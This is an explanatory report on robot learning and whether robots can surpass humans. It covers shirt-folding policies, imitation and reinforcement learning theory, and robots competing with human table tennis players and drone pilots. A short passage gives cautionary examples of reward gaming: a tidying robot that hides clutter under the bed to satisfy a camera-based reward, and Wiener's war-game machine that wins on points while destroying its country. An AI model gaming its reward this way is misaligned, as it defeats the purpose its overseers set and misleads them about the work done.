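# Could robots that learn from experience surpass humans, and what would it take?

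## What the question means and how robots learn

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which machines acquire physical skills from examples and practice. In the older approach, an engineer programs each motion in advance, which works well as long as every part arrives in the same place. A learning robot instead adjusts its behaviour using recordings of people doing the task, its own successes and failures, or both. Such robots now fold laundry, assemble boxes and make coffee, and some measurably improve with practice. Whether enough experience could enable them to surpass humans depends first on what "surpass" means.

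### Three senses of "surpass"

People use "surpass" for three different achievements. Narrow superhuman performance means beating the best humans at one defined task. Broad human-level performance means doing most of the physical tasks an ordinary adult can do, about as reliably and as fast. Human-level learning means learning a new physical task with no more instruction and practice than an adult needs.

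A robot can be superhuman at one narrow task and nothing else. In August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. According to the Associated Press report *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026), it then crashed into a padded barrier, as did several of its rivals. Staff rushed in with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left the track on stretchers. AFP's *Humanoids break records at Beijing Robot Games* (2026) describes other robots at the Games that failed to start or collapsed just after the gun.

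Robots' winning time over 400 metres fell from 88 seconds in 2025 to about 38 in 2026, against a human record of 43. But some of the speed comes from building a body for sprinting. Popa (2026) reported in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that the phone maker Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games. The same applies to robots' victories over people at table tennis and drone racing.

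Most people imagine a household robot performing at a human level across many tasks. *Toward Embodied AGI*, a 2025 review of AI systems with bodies, sets the goal as "diverse, open-ended real-world tasks at a human-level proficiency". It lays out five levels on the way there. The lowest is a machine that helps with a limited set of elementary tasks, and a robot that can only sprint has not reached it.

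Human-level learning is the hardest of the three to judge from a demonstration video, because the video shows the finished skill but none of the training behind it. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of AI-driven robots in healthcare, rates learning and generalization separately because a machine can be strong in one and weak in the other. A company with enough money could in principle give a robot breadth by training it on one task at a time, with a huge amount of data for each, but the robot would still learn slowly. A robot that learned as fast as an adult would need much less data to reach the same breadth.

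### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

"Experience" can mean six things here: human demonstrations, human corrections, the robot's own attempts, other robots' attempts, attempts in a simulator, and video of people. Folding a shirt is a good task for seeing what each contributes, because researchers have tried all six on it or on similar tasks.

A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into what it does next. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the company Physical Intelligence, in which a robot with two arms folds a T-shirt on a table. The policy takes in images from three cameras and the positions of the arms and grippers, and sends out new joint positions 50 times a second. The time limit for one shirt is 200 seconds, so a single fold can take up to 10,000 commands. The policy is a neural network, a very large array of adjustable numbers,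 with no code written specifically for sleeves. Training compares the network's output with a better output and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, a process that Construction Physics explains starting from the linear algebra.

The better output usually comes first from a person. In teleoperation, someone controls the robot's arms remotely to fold the shirt while the robot records everything. Imitation learning then trains the policy to do what the person did in each recorded situation. Collecting these demonstrations is slow. For RT-2, a Google model from 2023, workers teleoperated 13 robots over 17 months to collect more than 130,000 demonstrations, according to Understanding AI. Imitation learning also lets small errors grow. If a slip leaves the shirt crumpled in a way that no demonstrator ever produced, the policy has no example to copy, so its next slip is bigger.

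RT-2 mattered because it built on a model already trained on web images and text. Google taught that model to respond to a camera image and an instruction with numbers that set the gripper's position, rotation and opening, which made it a vision-language-action model. When asked to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot pushed the can to her photograph, although she had never appeared in the robot data. A shirt-folding robot benefits in the same way, because its model has already learned from web data what a collar is. It still needs to learn the movements, which is hard. It learns them through fine-tuning, which is further training of a general model on data from one task, robot or site. Amin and colleagues first trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tuned it on laundry.

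Corrections teach a robot what to do after it has crumpled the cloth. In *ClothDojo* (2026), a garment-folding project in simulation, the policy made 800 attempts per task. A person picked out attempts where the robot was stuck in a loop or had made the cloth much worse, restored that moment in the simulator, and finished the job by teleoperation. The policy then trained on these corrections along with the original demonstrations. It still copied only human actions, and its own attempts were used only to find where it needed help. *FoldNet++* (2026) gets a similar effect without a person by adding deliberate errors to computer-generated demonstrations, so that the data include a missed grasp followed by a second try.

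One entrant in a 2026 folding competition ran into a limit of this method. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes how the entrant built a tool for correcting the policy in simulation, got it working, and found that the policy already folded better than its teacher could through the controls. The controls were clumsy, though, and the result might have been very different if the teacher had folded with bare hands.

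To get beyond copying, the robot has to learn from its own attempts. This is called reinforcement learning, in which the robot trains by trial and error to score higher on a measure of success called the reward. Amin and colleagues used a very simple reward. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the robot loses 1 point for every step, plus a large fixed number of points if it fails. A successful fold therefore scores minus the number of steps it took, so the robot scores higher both by succeeding and by finishing faster.

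A single verdict after thousands of commands says little about which of them were good. For that the researchers trained a second network, a value function, which predicts how well things will turn out from the present situation. Here it estimates (as a negative number) how many steps remain until the shirt is folded. The worth of a stretch of movement, called its advantage, is then

advantage = rewards collected during the stretch + value at its end − value at its start.

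Suppose the value function estimates that the shirt is 1,000 steps from done, the robot works for 50 steps, and the estimate drops to 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, which means the robot got 50 steps further than the value function expected. If the robot instead drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150. The policy trains on both good and bad stretches, each labeled by whether its advantage cleared a threshold. When the robot is put to work, the policy always runs with the label set to "positive".

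To test whether this could remove one particular mistake, the researchers laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position where the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly with the collar up 97% of the time. That is a good result for reinforcement learning but far from human-level learning, since most adults would need to be told only once to keep the collar up. People also still had to reset the scene and judge the outcomes.

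Robots have an advantage over people here because a policy is a file that can be copied. Fleet learning pools the experience of many robots to improve one shared policy, which every robot then uses. Amin and colleagues did this on a small scale with four robots folding T-shirts and shorts, and two rounds of practice raised output by about half. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to whole fleets.

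In a simulator, shirts cost almost nothing and many copies of the robot can practise at once. The difficulty is simulation-to-reality transfer, which means taking a policy trained in the simulator and running it on a physical robot. Simulated cotton may not bend and cling quite as real cotton does.

Video of people is the most plentiful kind of experience but the hardest to use. A clip of someone folding a shirt shows how the cloth should move, but contains no joint positions for a robot to copy. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual approach, in which a network learns what should happen next from human video and learns movements the robot can carry out from robot data. The GR-1 model, for example, learned to predict upcoming frames of first-person video before it learned robot actions.

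This has led to a newer kind of policy, the world-action model. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) starts from the world model, which predicts what will happen if the robot acts in a given way but does not choose the action. A vision-language-action model chooses the action without predicting what will happen. A world-action model does both, predicting the next video frames, in which the sleeve comes over, together with the arm movements that should bring it over. Early versions generated the video first and used a separate module to infer the movements from it, so errors in the predicted video caused errors in the arm's movements. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes the shift since then to a single network trained on both video and movements, in which learning to predict cloth also shapes the part that moves the arms.

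Because such a model generates frames together with the matching movements, it could also train on generated attempts that no robot has carried out. *EVO-WAM* (2026) tries to do this, but shirts in the generated attempts may fold in ways real shirts do not.

### Measuring reliability

This report uses three measures of performance. Success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it also reflects speed. Time between failures is how long the robot works, on average, before something goes wrong.

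Success rate and throughput can favor different robots. A robot that takes four minutes per shirt and never fails folds 15 an hour. One that takes two minutes but fails on every tenth shirt folds 27 and leaves three for somebody to redo. Accepting more failures for more speed may be fine for laundry, but it would not be for carrying hot soup to a patient.

A robot with a success rate in the nineties is often still well short of human performance, because small risks compound over a long task. If a task has 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

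| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

The table assumes that steps fail independently and that any failure ruins the task. But if a robot slips on 1% of steps and notices and repairs nine out of ten slips, its effective failure rate is 0.1% per step, which moves it down a whole row. This is why so much of the folding work goes into second grasps.

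A robot that succeeds at 99% of its tasks and does 200 tasks in an eight-hour shift fails about twice a shift. One person minding ten such robots would have to deal with a failure about every 24 minutes. To fail only once in 20 shifts, each robot would need a success rate of 99.975%.

A long run is good evidence that a robot can keep going, but much weaker evidence about how often it fails. Amin and colleagues had their robot make espresso for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Their time limit for a double espresso was 200 seconds, so the robot had time to make over 230 in 13 hours. Its measured success rate was somewhere above 90%. At 95%, about a dozen of those coffees would have gone wrong.

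### Moravec's paradox

Many researchers expected physical skill to be the last thing machines would master. Their reason is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement. In the early 1970s, as Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot*, reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often did worse than a six-month-old child. Two decades later, a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

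His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly died, so large parts of the brain are very well organized for it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and humans are not very good at it. People think reasoning is the harder skill only because everybody can do things like pick up a cup.

A skill's evolutionary age doesn't fully explain why it is hard for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is ancient too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that selection kept acting on it. He also argues that we misjudge such skills because we rate a task as hard when the best performers are far better than the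 average one, and almost everyone is about equally good at heavily selected skills.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts Moravec's paradox. In Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that the pattern may come from which tasks researchers choose to discuss. He says they leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, so the tasks that remain look like a paradox. He also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a skill that machines could not master, until deep learning transformed it around 2012, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s.

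Narayanan is right that this is no law, and the vision example counts against treating it as one. But the lag in robotics still needs explaining, and Erdil's essay contains a second explanation that has less to do with evolution. Machines have done best where they could train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. The web is full of text but has almost no recordings of the joint movements that fold a shirt. Moravec thought robots would have to gather their own experience, first from "pleasure" and "pain" signals and then from rehearsal in simulation, which he expected between 2010 and 2030. Practice could solve the problem if missing data is the main obstacle, but if the brain's learning methods are much better, robots will need either better methods or far more practice than people do.

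## Theory: whether a learner can outdo its teachers

A robot that only copies people has no guarantee of matching them, let alone beating them, but one that learns from its own results can in principle keep improving until it reaches the limits set by its body and the task. Versions of both ideas appeared in the first years of computing.

### Turing, Samuel and Wiener

Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people, working for fifty years, might write a program that could pass for a human in conversation. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. A reward would make this "child machine" more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely to. He had built one and taught it a few things, but admitted that his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

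Turing also saw that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives little information, at most one bit for each. For example, Amin and colleagues' 1,200 practice attempts with the orange T-shirt produced 1,200 verdicts of success or failure, which is at most 1,200 bits, or about 150 characters of text (timing each attempt added a little more). Turing proposed also giving the machine instructions in a language, so that it would need far fewer punishments. Demonstrations serve a similar purpose for robots today.

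Arthur Samuel of IBM then wrote a checkers program that learned to play better than he did. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach by adding up weighted features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. The program learned by changing the weights. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the earlier score had been too low, it gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favor. This scoring method is an early form of the value function that robots use now.

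The program practiced by playing against a copy of itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game while the other, Beta, kept them fixed. When Alpha proved stronger, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Samuel reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. He had given it the rules, a list of features that might matter and a sense of direction, but no expert strategy.

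In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) took this as proof that machines can go beyond the limits of their designers, which he thought made them dangerous as well as useful. A fast machine may finish acting before anybody understands what it is doing. It may also pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Wiener imagined a machine that learned strategy from war games with badly chosen scoring rules, and warned that it could win "a nominal victory on points" while destroying the country it served.

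### How copying errors compound

Samuel's program could overtake him because it learned from winning and losing. A policy trained by imitation learns only from its teacher's actions, and small departures from them can greatly reduce its performance.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the teacher's choice on a fraction e of steps, measured in situations that the teacher gets into. Then over T steps

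cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + T²e.

With T = 100 and e = 0.001, a policy makes only 0.1 mistakes per run on average, but the extra loss can be as high as 10. The worst case is when all the mistakes fall on the first step. The policy then has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately, and because it has never seen how to recover, it may lose all 100 steps, for an average loss of 10. If the mistakes fall evenly across the run, the loss is closer to 5, but it still roughly quadruples when the task doubles in length.

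Ross and colleagues' remedy was a method called DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. The policy controls the robot, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it gets into. The policy then retrains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the policy ends up with error rate e in the situations that it causes itself, the bound becomes

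cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + uTe,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1, a hundred times lower than before.

That improvement requires the policy to keep its error rate at 0.001 in a wider range of situations, including messy ones, which is harder. It also requires mistakes to be repairable. If the teacher would need 20 steps to undo a mistake, at full cost for each step, u is 20 and the extra cost can reach 2. If the robot has dropped an egg, u may be as large as the number of steps left, in which case the advantage over plain copying disappears.

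The T² also comes partly from how people train the copy. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed a training rule that penalizes a network more when it gave the teacher's actual choice a lower probability. They proved that with this rule, the shortfall from plain copying grows only in proportion to T. The proof requires a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a network that can represent the teacher's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. In their tests on a simulated walker, the copy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

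This guarantee doesn't carry over to robots in general. A robot that copies joint angles will always be off by a little, whereas a program that copies chess moves can get a move exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarges the error by 5%, for example, a gripper that starts 1 millimetre off will be about 13 centimetres off after 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 commands a second.

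The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. The teacher's corrections keep each system steady, but the corrections that work for one would make the other unstable. Each system also settles by itself, so a learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be copying the teacher. A learner that does copy the teacher has to guess which system it is in, and a wrong guess makes small errors grow. This is a worst case, so it does not mean that every copied skill will fail within seconds.

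The result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current situation and use at most a simple kind of randomness. Robot builders had already moved away from such policies for practical reasons, and most now use action chunking, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of movements and the robot carries them out before the policy receives new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. This condition usually holds for a robot arm, because its motor controllers keep pulling it toward the commanded position, but not for a humanoid, which falls over if it stops correcting its balance.

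For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from the teacher's normal runs can avoid the exponential growth. Zhang and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the teacher's commands during some demonstrations is enough to avoid it, because the recordings then include small deviations and the teacher's recoveries from them. The deliberate errors in *FoldNet++* serve much the same purpose.

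Newer experiments suggest that stability is only part of why chunking works. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A person's action was easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier. On these tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an old image did as well as chunking. In other settings, chunking had a further benefit because it acted like a combination of policies with different delays. The theorems correctly describe what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to which fix matters most on a given robot.

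These bounds guarantee at most that the copy will match its teacher, but they don't rule out its doing better. If a demonstrator fumbles at random, a policy that learns the usual action in each situation will leave out most of the fumbles. The folding entrant whose policy beat his own clumsy teleoperation may have benefited from a similar effect. But copying provides no signal that would favor a faster fold than any the teachers showed.

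### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning does have such a signal. Its central result is the policy improvement theorem, which needs two definitions. For a policy π, let v_π(s) be the total reward the robot can expect if it starts in situation s and follows π. Let q_π(s, a) be the total it can expect if it first takes action a and follows π after that. In the notation of *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the theorem covers any new policy π′ that meets this condition:

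if q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s) in every situation s, then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every situation s.

Suppose that taking the new policy's action once and then going back to the old policy is never worse than following the old policy throughout. Then following the new policy all the time is never worse either. Changing the first action does no harm, and for the same reason neither does changing the second, then the third, and so on until the robot is following the new policy at every step.

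A standard example comes from *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. A robot moves around a four-by-four grid with exits in two opposite corners, and it loses 1 point for each move. At first it moves at random, and it needs an average of 22 moves to get out from either of the other two corners and 18 from a square diagonally next to an exit. Two of that diagonal square's neighbors are an average of 14 moves from getting out, and the other two are 20. If the robot steps to one of the better neighbors and then moves at random, it needs an average of 1 + 14 = 15 moves instead of 18. If it makes the same comparison on every square and always takes the best move, it gets out in 2 moves from the diagonal square and 3 from a corner without an exit, without being shown a route.

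Repeating this procedure leads to the best possible policy. A round of improvement cannot make the policy worse, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that if choosing the best action everywhere brings no improvement, the old policy was already optimal. The same holds if the starting policy is a copy of a human. So if a person's way of folding a shirt isn't the best one for a robot with two grippers, the procedure leads toward a better one.

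The theorem requires exact values, but a robot can only estimate them from a limited number of attempts. The action with the highest estimate tends to be one that the robot has overrated, so a round of real practice can make its policy worse.

### What a robot may lack

The theorem also takes the reward as given, and a learner with the wrong reward gets better and better at the wrong task. Samuel noted that reversing the sign on the piece count would make his program play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and practice would only make it better at losing them. That mistake would be obvious after one game, but a similar mistake is less obvious with a household robot. If the reward for tidying a room depends on how little clutter a camera can see, the robot can earn the full reward by pushing everything under the bed.

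Exploration is a harder problem. A robot can only compare actions whose results it knows something about, and when nothing guides the search, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose a task takes 10 decisions with four options each, only one sequence works, and the robot finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded. Trying sequences at random takes about a million attempts (4^10) on average. At 200 seconds per attempt, as with the T-shirts, that is more than six years. With 20 decisions it takes about a trillion attempts, which would take one robot seven million years and a thousand robots that share their results seven thousand years.

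Samuel faced this problem in checkers, where he estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries, even at three choices per nanosecond. His program avoided that search by using the piece count to judge partway through a game how well it was doing. If the robot gets similar feedback, learning after each of its 20 decisions whether it chose correctly, it needs at most 80 tries.

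Demonstrations help just as much. A policy that has learned from people to make each decision correctly 90% of the time will get all 20 right in about 12% of attempts, which is plenty for reinforcement learning to work with. Copying is therefore a very good way to get a policy to the point where it can start to improve through practice, even if it may be a poor way to beat a teacher.

Practice also requires a chance to try again. Samuel's program could lose a game and start another without harming anyone. Wiener pointed out that no machine could learn nuclear war this way, because by the time it had enough experience humanity would probably be gone. It would have to learn from war games, and its success would depend on how well the games matched reality. A robot that lifts frail patients has the same problem. It cannot drop people to learn how bad that is, so it has to rely on demonstrations,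 dummies and simulators, and any difference between a dummy and a patient is a risk.

Finally, the theorem's condition has to hold in every situation, including rare ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem for imitation, where a robot with low error on the demonstrations can still fail if they leave out situations it will meet. A fleet helps because it meets rare situations much more often. If one shirt in 10,000 has some oddity, a robot that folds a shirt every 200 seconds around the clock will see it about once every 23 days, while a fleet of 1,000 such robots will see it about 43 times a day. Adding robots does little, though, for a blind search through long sequences.

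### Know-how that nobody can put into words

Some philosophers doubted that machines could acquire human skill at all. Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a face among thousands or ride a bicycle without being able to say how. The economist David Autor later treated this as a major barrier to automation, since a programmer cannot write a procedure that nobody can describe.

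Hubert Dreyfus went further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that skilled people respond to a whole situation with a trained body rather than by following hidden rules. He thought they notice what matters because they have bodies and needs. On this view, adding more rules would never produce a skill.

Both men were largely right about rules, since engineers did struggle to write down how to see or grasp. But a machine that learns doesn't need such a description. Samuel could not program some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use, because he could not define them. His program improved without them, partly by using features unrelated to ordinary checkers lore, some of which he had found by accident. Go experts often cannot explain their moves, yet in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

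Turing had already answered part of the objection in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every circumstance. But he distinguished such rules from laws of behavior, the regularities that a person's body and brain obey whether or not anybody can state them. Such laws could exist even if nobody can write a complete rulebook, so the lack of one does not show that people are not machines.

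A stronger version of Dreyfus's argument still stands. In later work he accepted that his objection about rules doesn't apply to neural networks, but he doubted that they would generalize as people do without a similar body and similar needs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a related argument about touch. Both are claims about what a robot must sense and care about to learn well, which experiments can test, and neither shows that learning is impossible.

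Tacit knowledge also makes it hard to write a reward, a difficulty that Polanyi's argument did not emphasize. People often cannot say what counts as a tidy kitchen or a gentle grip, though they know one when they see it. A person can judge each attempt instead, but then the robot faces Turing's problem of learning from judgments that each carry little information.

### Cost and breadth

Theory therefore shows that a robot can surpass its teachers at a task, given a good reward, enough varied experience and room to improve, but not how much experience a real robot would need. The exponential results are worst cases that demonstrations or feedback partway through can avoid, but no theorem gives the number of attempts needed to learn to make a bed. The remaining gap can be large. Years after Samuel described a checkers program that could outplay him, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the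 Game of Checkers. II* reported that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters.

Improvement across many tasks is even less certain, because the improvement theorem covers only one reward at a time. A robot that folds shirts perfectly may still be bad at pouring soup. In 1959 Samuel contrasted two ways to build a learning machine. One was a randomly connected network that learned from reward and punishment and might eventually learn anything, but he thought practical versions were a long way off. He chose the other, a structure designed for one kind of problem, which someone would have to reprogram for each new use. Today's robot policies are much closer to the general network, but engineers still often fine-tune them for each task.

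## Matches between robots and human champions

Sport gives the clearest evidence that robots can beat the best people at a physical skill, because a match has a score and an opponent trying to win. Since 2022 robots have beaten champions at drone racing and professionals at table tennis, and humanoids have run faster than any human. The drones and the table tennis robot learned mostly by trial and error in simulators, so their matches also show how well that kind of learning carries over to real machines.

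### Ace and the table tennis professionals

A hard table tennis shot travels at more than 20 metres a second and covers the length of the table in about 0.14 seconds. Elite players take about 0.23 seconds to react, so they anticipate the shot by watching their opponent's movements before the ball leaves the racket. Ace, a robot built by Sony's AI research division, needs to anticipate much less. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), it starts moving 20.2 milliseconds after seeing the ball, less than a tenth of the human reaction time.

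Ace uses nine cameras that take 200 pictures a second to locate the ball to within millimetres. Three more, called event cameras, follow the ball with moving mirrors and telephoto lenses and measure its spin up to 700 times a second. Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes, so the camera doesn't have to wait for the next full picture. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* lists the arm's eight joints as two that slide and six that rotate. The arm also has a cup for the ball, so Ace can serve with one arm.

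Ace learned its strokes in a simulator, starting from situations that Sony's engineers took from recordings of human play. During training, the value function received perfect information about the simulated ball, while the policy received only the kind of imperfect readings that real cameras provide. The policy therefore got accurate feedback on its shots without learning to depend on information it would lack in a match. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, had not expected this method to work on a physical robot, but the policy ran on the real arm with no further training.

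Ace's first big test came in April 2025, when it played five "elite" players and two professionals under international rules, with licensed umpires. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* defines elite players as people with over ten years' experience who train for about 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both against the professionals, though it took a game from one of them. Sony AI (2026) reported that Ace won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who won eight in total from theirs. Ace also returned over 75% of balls at spins of up to about 72 turns a second, which is less than half the heaviest spin in the sport.

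In December 2025 Ace beat a professional for the first time and lost to another. Between February and April 2026 it played eight more professionals, none of whom had faced it before. The table's results come from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Each match was the best of three games. Men and women have separate world rankings.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
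|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 17 February | 100% | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Shiomi, again | 32 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 25 March | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

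Ace won nearly all its matches against the women, including Miyuu Kihara, who was 26th in the world at the time. It did much worse against the men. Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the eight, beat it every time. Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could reach the top ten among women and about 50th among men, because a man with more power or a better serve might break through its defense. The results fit her guess about the women's ranking better than her guess about the men's, since none of the men who beat Ace had ever ranked above 99th.

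The percentages are based on very few matches. Ace's 33% against Ryuzaki may mean that it won one match out of three. The matches were also best of three, which leaves more to luck than the longer matches usually played at top tournaments. A few of the listed games ended 11–10, although standard rules require a two-point lead, so the format may have differed slightly from a normal tournament.

Ace also had the advantage of being new to everybody. Hirano said she normally plays on an opponent's nerves and expectations but could not do this with a robot. Ace, meanwhile, had trained on shots from earlier matches against professionals. People might do better once they had studied its habits, such as hitting the ball very soon after the bounce. Shiomi did worse on her second visit, but that is weak evidence against this possibility, because Sony may have improved Ace in the three weeks between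 visits.

After April 2025, Sony doubled the policy network to about 4.5 million adjustable numbers and enlarged the value function about eightfold, to 51.5 million. One policy now played nine kinds of shot (three directions, each with three kinds of spin), whereas the earlier system had switched among several networks. Training now included shots from the 2025 matches and from later sessions with professionals. These shots were faster and left less time to react, so the engineers also rewarded the policy for moving early to where the ball would arrive.

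The engineers also used match data to improve the simulator's models of how the ball flies, bounces off the table and leaves the racket. One error appeared only when stronger opponents made the rallies faster. The simulator had overestimated air drag on very fast shots, so a smash that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality.

The engineers also took more than 4 kilograms off the robot and gave two of its joints stronger motors. Sony AI credits most of the progress to retraining, but because so much changed at once, no one can tell from the results how much came from learning and how much from the motors. Ace does improve with experience, but engineers do much of the work of turning one month's matches into the next month's training.

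### Drone racing

Drone racing pilots wear goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone, and steer it through gates. In 2019 a professional pilot finished a course in 6 seconds, while the best autonomous drone took 11, according to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). In 2022 a University of Zurich drone called Swift won several races against champions and set the fastest time. *SkyDreamer* (2025) gives the date of the first such victory as 2023, the year Swift's makers published their results.

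Swift carried a stereo camera and a motion sensor. Its makers had trained it with motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the drone very precisely, to correct errors in its estimates of its own position. Such tracking can matter a lot. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena equipped to provide this data, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it. The second opponent may also have been better, which could explain the difference.

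The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) did not allow this help at its first drone championship in April 2025. Each autonomous drone had one camera and a motion sensor, and teams could not use external tracking or measure the track precisely. Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* reported that a drone from TU Delft in the Netherlands beat 13 other AI teams and then three human world champions in a knockout.

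None of the three champions finished their race against the drone. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives the drone's times for two laps of an 11-gate course as 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. In the final, neither the drone nor the pilot has a finishing time. The three pilots' best time elsewhere in the knockout was 19.71 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster, but staying in the air mattered as much as speed.

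The Delft team could trade speed for reliability. Its most cautious policy took about 23 seconds and finished 88% of its 43 flights, while one that took about 17 seconds finished five out of seven. Both crashes happened because the drone accelerated harder than its motion sensor could measure. The team then had the drone switch to a calculated acceleration whenever the sensor hit its limit, and it completed the next three flights.

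The policy was tiny, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, and it sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. It learned entirely in simulation. The team varied the simulated drone's physical properties, usually by 40% or 50%, so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulated drone and the real one. The team also made limited use of real flights to learn. After a crash knocked the camera out of line, they flew a cautious lap and used the drone's video of the gates to work out the camera's new angle.

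The following year, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi in a best-of-nine final, as Dajani (2026) describes in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. The drone had flown the championship's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones*. Kim often let it take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. They were tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the ninth race and could not recover.

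Five wins to four is the closest possible result in a nine-race final, so it is weak evidence that people are still better. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that unfamiliar lighting could throw off the drone's camera, that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors, and that the drone, unlike a human pilot, cannot recover from a crash. In a race between four autonomous drones at the same event, two clipped gates almost at once, a third spun off course and only one finished.

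### Learning to race in traffic

A drone that gets ahead in a two-drone race can mostly ignore its opponent, but this doesn't work when four drones are heading for the same gate. In a four-way race in 2025, the Delft drone flew into another team's drone because it had no way of detecting other drones. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind, used league self-play to address this problem in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

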